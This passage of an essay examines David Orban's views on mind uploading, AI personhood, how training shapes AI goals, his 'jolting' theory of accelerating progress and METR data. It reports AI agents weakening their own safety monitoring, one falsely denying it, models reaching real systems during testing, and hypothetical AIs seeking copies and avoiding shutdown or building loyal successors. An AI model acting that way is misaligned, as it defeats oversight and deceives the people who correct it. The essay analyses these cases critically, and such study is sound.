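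The pressure would also continue after uploading. Orban says uploads must take in AI components to cope with the society around them, so an upload who wanted to stay mostly human would face the same pressure as the lawyer. Anna might join her group by choice, then fade away because stopping would put her at too great a disadvantage. In *We Are About to Colonize the Solar System*, a June 2026 interview with the Italian news agency Adnkronos, Orban called refusing technology "the only way to lose with certainty". He was talking about work and today's AI, but if people are certain to lose by refusing, their choice to accept isn't very free.

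### AIs as separate persons

In his September 2025 keynote in Dubai, *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI and Robots*, Orban promised "new degrees of freedom", the same phrase he had used for uploads in Formiche. This time he expected the freedom to come from machines that work for people. He imagined a teenager, used to telling robots what to do, who cannot believe that his father once gave orders to other humans and called them employees. People in this future might become rock stars in their sixties or go to space, without uploading their minds or merging with AI.

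The keynote is less clear about what the machines are. Its household robots obey, but Orban also wants an airliner that would refuse a suicidal pilot's order to crash, and he imagines it answering, "Sorry, I don't want to die". If an aircraft can want to live, a household robot might too, and then the boy's reluctance to order people about should extend to it.

Eight months later Orban discussed the status of AIs directly in a talk at Bicocca, a university in Milan. He titled the written version *Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms*, with the subtitle "The rights of AIs as a path to flourishing in the 21st century". A right is normally a claim that one party holds against others, so the language of rights suits AIs that live beside humans much better than AIs that have become parts of them.

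Mark Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, explains that legal personhood could let AIs own property, sign contracts and sue people, and notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that anything people can manufacture and quickly replicate would become a "vector of power for capital" if it had legal responsibility. Her point about replication is strong, because if each copy had a vote, anyone who could pay for a million copies could buy an election.

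Orban's uploads would create the same problem, although they start out as people. *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons*, a newsletter post about a paper on artificial personhood, points out that an artificial person could split into identical copies, merge again or restore itself from an earlier version. It also reports the paper's proposal for a new legal category. Anna's group would need such a category because it could claim one vote, four votes, or one for every instance it chose to run. Bryson's rule would avoid the problem by giving the group no votes, but if the upload is conscious, Anna would lose her rights on the day she uploaded.

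Orban hasn't withdrawn the 2021 essay, and he still expects humans and AIs to draw closer physically. Three weeks after the Bicocca talk, he told Adnkronos that people would choose brain–computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between the brain and a machine. Paralysed patients already use them to compose sentences that a computer speaks in a synthesised version of their own voice. He expects the first adventurous healthy users within five years, and thinks that within ten many people will wonder how they could do without one. But he describes humans and AIs as separate sides "straining to understand each other", and an interface helps them communicate without merging them into one mind. He now forecasts a close partnership. The complete merger described in the Formiche essay may still follow, but it is no longer his main focus.

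Even the partnership may need less surgery than Orban thinks. He cites the chip in his hand as support for his forecast, but admits that his phone is more convenient in a café. If glasses or an earpiece can give people most of what they want from an AI, few healthy people will have a reason to undergo brain surgery.

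## AI's goals and the speed of its progress

In 2016, an interviewer from la Lettura contrasted Orban with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who feared that AI could destroy humanity. Orban said that there were no guarantees but that he was "cautiously optimistic", because the goals of future systems will depend on how people design and reward them and on the moral principles they contain. He expected the next 20 to 30 years to be crucial.

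He was talking about strong AI, which can adapt itself to many kinds of goals, unlike narrow AI, which does one kind of task. A strong AI might run a city, he said, and plan for an ageing population and a changing climate better than people have. Another might explore space. It would want to be tiny, so that a laser could push it, and to exist in billions of copies, so that losing a few million would not matter. He thought Hollywood's portrayal of robots that want power and conquest would come to seem naive.

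His space explorer shows why an AI without such motives could still be dangerous. It has no desire for power, yet it multiplies and spreads because copies help it explore. An AI with another harmless-sounding goal could likewise seek energy, copies of itself and freedom from interruption because they help it reach that goal. It could then come into conflict with people who need the energy or want to switch it off. Designers therefore have to get the goal and its limits right, as well as leave out human vices.

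### The car at the red light

Orban used the driverless car as evidence that designers can set such limits. The car has to take its passenger to a destination, but it stops at red lights because it doesn't pursue that goal "at any cost". He also mentioned the Google engineers whose job was to encode the cars' rules of behaviour. That detail weakens the example, because when an engineer has written a rule such as "stop at red", a colleague can read, test and correct it.

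Today's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, get most of their goals from training. Developers reward the behaviour they like, and the training process adjusts billions of numbers in the model to make that behaviour more likely. The resulting goal isn't written anywhere in the code. For example, a car could learn to drive purely from rewards, with a bonus for arriving early and a penalty for each ticket. It might learn to stop at all red lights, or only at those with cameras. If every light in training had a camera, both habits would earn the same score, and the engineers would find out which one the car had learned only when it reached a red light without a camera.

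Experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that training sometimes generalised well and sometimes badly. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported that training older Claude models on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits, a result much like the example of the car that learned about cameras. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked far better and cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The choice of training therefore matters, as Orban said it would. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

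Failures have also occurred outside such experiments. By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. ABC News then reported two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the cause might be benign over-persistence but had no explanation it found satisfactory. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) mentions several earlier cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing. The number of published cases doesn't show how often agents fail, and most may behave well most of the time. But OpenAI chose the rewards and still could not explain what its agents did. Orban's optimism requires designers to be able to tell which goals their training has produced, which so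 far they often can't do.

### An Apollo programme for morality

Even if people could control AI perfectly, they would still have to choose its goals. Orban told la Lettura that people had spent centuries improving agriculture, architecture and engineering but had never developed a science of ethics, making do with Bronze Age clay tablets and Shakespeare's sonnets. He said the engineers programming driverless cars had nothing comparable to the science that bridge builders use to keep bridges from collapsing. He called for a worldwide programme on the science of morality, on the scale of the Apollo programme.

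He leaves Aristotle, Kant and Mill out of his history, but Parfit gives his view some support. Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by observing that ethics without religion is a very young subject, and saw this as a reason to hope for progress.

The bridge is a poor model, however, because everyone agrees that a bridge should stay up. Suppose crash data showed that slower driverless cars would save 100 pedestrians a year and add ten million hours to passengers' travel time. If better data lowered the 100 to 20, many people would change their minds about the speed limit. But they could not work out from data alone how many hours a life is worth. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that premises describing only how things are cannot by themselves establish what people ought to do.

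Apollo also had a target that anyone could check, landing people on the Moon and bringing them back alive. A moral programme would first have to choose its target, and the easiest one to measure is how far people's preferences are satisfied. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) attributes the influence of this preference-based approach to an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists. He objects that ethics concerns what a flourishing life is and what people owe one another. A programme that began by equating morality with satisfied preferences would have assumed an answer to the question it was meant to study.

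People also can't hand the question to AI yet. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested models on scoring philosophical arguments, and they did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A more modest programme could still do a lot of good by measuring the consequences of different rules, finding out where people really disagree, and testing whether an AI follows the principles its developers chose.

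### What counts as a jolt

The time available for such work depends on how fast AI progresses, and Orban has his own theory about that. He first presented it in an October 2019 podcast, *Jolting Technologies*, using the example of a rocket. The engines push equally hard throughout the ascent, but the rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its acceleration increases. A jolt is the rate at which acceleration changes. In the 2020 episode *NVIDIA Proves That AI Is Jolting*, he admitted that he had started with "very few data points".

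The formal version came in July 2025, in a paper also called *Jolting Technologies* (2025). If C(t) is a measure of AI capability at time t, its first derivative C′ is the speed of improvement, its second derivative C″ is the acceleration, and its third derivative C‴ is the jolt. To compare different technologies, Orban defines two normalised versions:

- J = C‴ / C
- J_N = (C‴ × C) / (C′ × C″), which has no units

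He then defines "superexponential growth" as growth with a positive third derivative. Most people use the term for growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth can have a positive third derivative without being faster than exponential, as three simple curves show.

| Capability curve | Third derivative | Time to double from t | J_N |
|---|---|---|---|
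| C = e^(kt), with k > 0 | k³e^(kt), positive | ln 2 / k, constant | 1 |
| C = t³ | 6, positive | about 0.26t, lengthening | 1/3 |
| C = 1/(T − t), for t < T | 6/(T − t)⁴, positive | (T − t)/2, shrinking | 3 |

The first curve is ordinary exponential growth, and it already meets Orban's definition of superexponential. The second has derivatives 3t², 6t and 6, so J_N = 6t³/18t³ = 1/3. It rises from 1 in year one to 8, 27 and 64 in the next three years, so its yearly growth factor falls from 8 to 3.4 to 2.4. Only the third curve behaves as the theory requires. Ten years before T, it takes five years to double, then two and a half years to double again, and it becomes infinite at T.

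Orban partly concedes this, writing that a positive jolt is "necessary but not sufficient" for shrinking doubling times and must also be large enough relative to the lower derivatives. But in the next paragraph he calls shrinking doubling times "a direct consequence of a positive jolt", and the t³ curve is a counterexample. A positive jolt isn't necessary either. The third derivative of C = 10 + t² is zero, yet its doubling time falls from 3.2 years at the start to 2.5 years at the end of year one. J_N would have been a better criterion than the sign of C‴, since it equals 1 for every exponential, fast or slow. A value that stayed well above 1 would at least distinguish AI progress from ordinary exponential growth.

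### A detector without real data

In the paper, Orban generated artificial data that followed exponential, S-shaped or jolting curves, added noise, and checked whether a detector could pick out the jolts. The detector smooths the data, estimates the derivatives, and combines measures of the peaks, the pattern and the duration. The paper contains no test on real AI progress, although one of its sections is titled "Empirical Evidence and Results". The last column below is an added illustration, which supposes that one series in ten really contains a jolt.

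| Noise | True positives | False positives | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% | 56% |
| High | 85% | 15% | 39% |

If 100 of 1,000 high-noise series contained jolts, the detector would find 85 of them and raise 135 false alarms among the other 900. So if jolts are rare, most alarms from noisy data would be wrong.

Orban's proposed test for false positives also conflicts with his definition of a jolt as a positive third derivative. The test checks how often the method "incorrectly" finds a jolt in exponential data, but such data always have a positive third derivative. A detector that rarely finds jolts in them must be responding to something narrower than his definition.

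Real benchmarks would be harder still. The simplest estimate of a third derivative combines four successive scores with weights of −1, 3, −3 and 1. If each score has an independent random error of one point, the estimate has a typical error of about 4.5 points. Smoothing reduces this error but can hide a sudden change or spread it out. Many benchmark scores also follow an S-curve as they approach 100 per cent. On the standard logistic S-curve, the third derivative is positive below about 21 per cent and again above 79 per cent, as progress levels off. Orban recommends leaving out saturated periods, so an analyst would first have to judge where saturation begins.

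The scale is a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat, and that measuring the speed of progress requires one. The choice of scale can determine whether there is a jolt at all. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every six months, a graph of that length in hours has a positive third derivative, but a graph of the number of doublings for the same models is a straight line, with a third derivative of zero.

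### Is progress still speeding up?

In the paper, Orban wrote that empirical validation "awaits suitable longitudinal data". Days later, in *Jolting Technologies Hypothesis Confirmed in Real-Time* (2025), he announced that the hypothesis had been validated, citing a fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. An AI's horizon is the time humans typically need for tasks that it completes half the time. On METR's own tasks, mostly software, the horizon had been doubling every seven months. The four-month figure came from a separate exercise, in which METR estimated horizons on nine other benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, video and self-driving. Doubling times on those benchmarks ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of four. Orban had mistaken a difference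 between two sets of tasks for a change over time. The METR post he quoted also noted that recent models were above the trend on METR's own tasks, which was better evidence of acceleration.

Later results support him more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026. The horizon of the best public models had gone from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. Doubling every seven months would have taken it to only about seven hours. However, METR had changed the tasks. Newsroom America reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the change in tasks.

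*METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's previous revision, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November figure. On these estimates, the doubling time roughly halved once and then stopped shrinking, which would be a switch to a steeper exponential. Orban, however, predicts that the doubling time will keep falling.

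He has made the same mistake with hardware. In *Shortening Doubling Rates Are The Engine of AGI Progress*, Orban argues that the chip maker NVIDIA improved performance ten-millionfold in ten years, when a "merely exponential" trend would have given less than a thousandfold. In a later post he puts the improvement at a millionfold. Steady exponential growth could produce either figure. For example, doubling every six months for ten years gives 20 doublings, or a little over a millionfold improvement. The start and end points show that progress was fast, but determining whether it was speeding up would require data from the years in between.

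In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true if improvements are getting harder to find and help from AI compensates for that.

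The best evidence for Orban's view comes from Anthropic. METR studied the company's research in October 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

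The rate of AI progress could double once without continuing to rise. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. Orban's theory depends on the second claim, which requires a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, increasing total research effort and producing still better AI. The loop must be strong enough for progress to accelerate even with a fixed supply of computing power. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first claim and moderately support the second, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still weaken the loop.

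### Risk, government and pausing

Orban had become more worried about the danger by April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In one ending, a superintelligent AI kills everyone; in the other, people shut down a misaligned system and keep control. In a commentary with the same title, Orban called alignment "scientifically unresolved", rejected the old objection that AIs have no goals of their own, and described the present as an "AI emergency". Writing as a father and grandfather, he called humanity's survival "paramount". But he also hoped that values such as curiosity and awe would survive "with us, or in any form", which could happen even in a future without people.

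Another 2025 publication, *The AI Paradox Report*, covers nearer risks. Orban surveyed 23 early adopters and placed 14 of them (61 per cent) in a group that benefits from AI but worries about its effects on society. Their greatest worry was the distortion of truth, at 7.0 out of 10. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. The report's claim that job fears are "overblown" has even weaker support, because it relies on these users' rating of 4.1, and people who benefit from AI at work are poor judges of other people's prospects. In 2016 Orban himself warned la Lettura that driverless vehicles would put two million American truckers out of work, doubted that many of them would become web designers, and suggested discussing a citizen's income.

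For governments, the jolting paper recommends continuous monitoring of AI progress, sunset clauses that make laws expire unless legislators renew them, and rapid response teams for new risks. It also recommends flexible regulatory sandboxes, investment in foresight and international cooperation. These measures don't depend on jolting, since plain exponential growth is also fast compared with lawmaking. During the two years a law might take to pass, AI's time horizon will grow elevenfold if it doubles every seven months, or a hundredfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

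The details need more work. Monitoring is limited by how much access evaluators get, and Anthropic's redactions show how much a company can keep from the public even when it lets evaluators in. A sunset clause removes outdated rules, but it also removes useful ones if legislators are too deadlocked to renew them. Orban's *Research & Code Repository* lists a toy model of how governments respond to accelerating technology, named after the PID controller, a type of device that holds a car at a speed the driver chooses. Governments have not agreed on how fast AI should progress.

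Orban takes no position on pausing AI development in the paper or in the *AI 2027* post, and none of the recent posts on his website is about a pause. He asks readers to talk to friends, contact their representatives and, if they can, work on AI safety. He clearly prefers the ending in which a committee votes to slow down. But in the scenario, that vote comes after monitors have caught an AI designing a successor loyal to itself, and Orban hasn't said whether he would favor stopping on weaker evidence, such as agents switching off their own monitoring.
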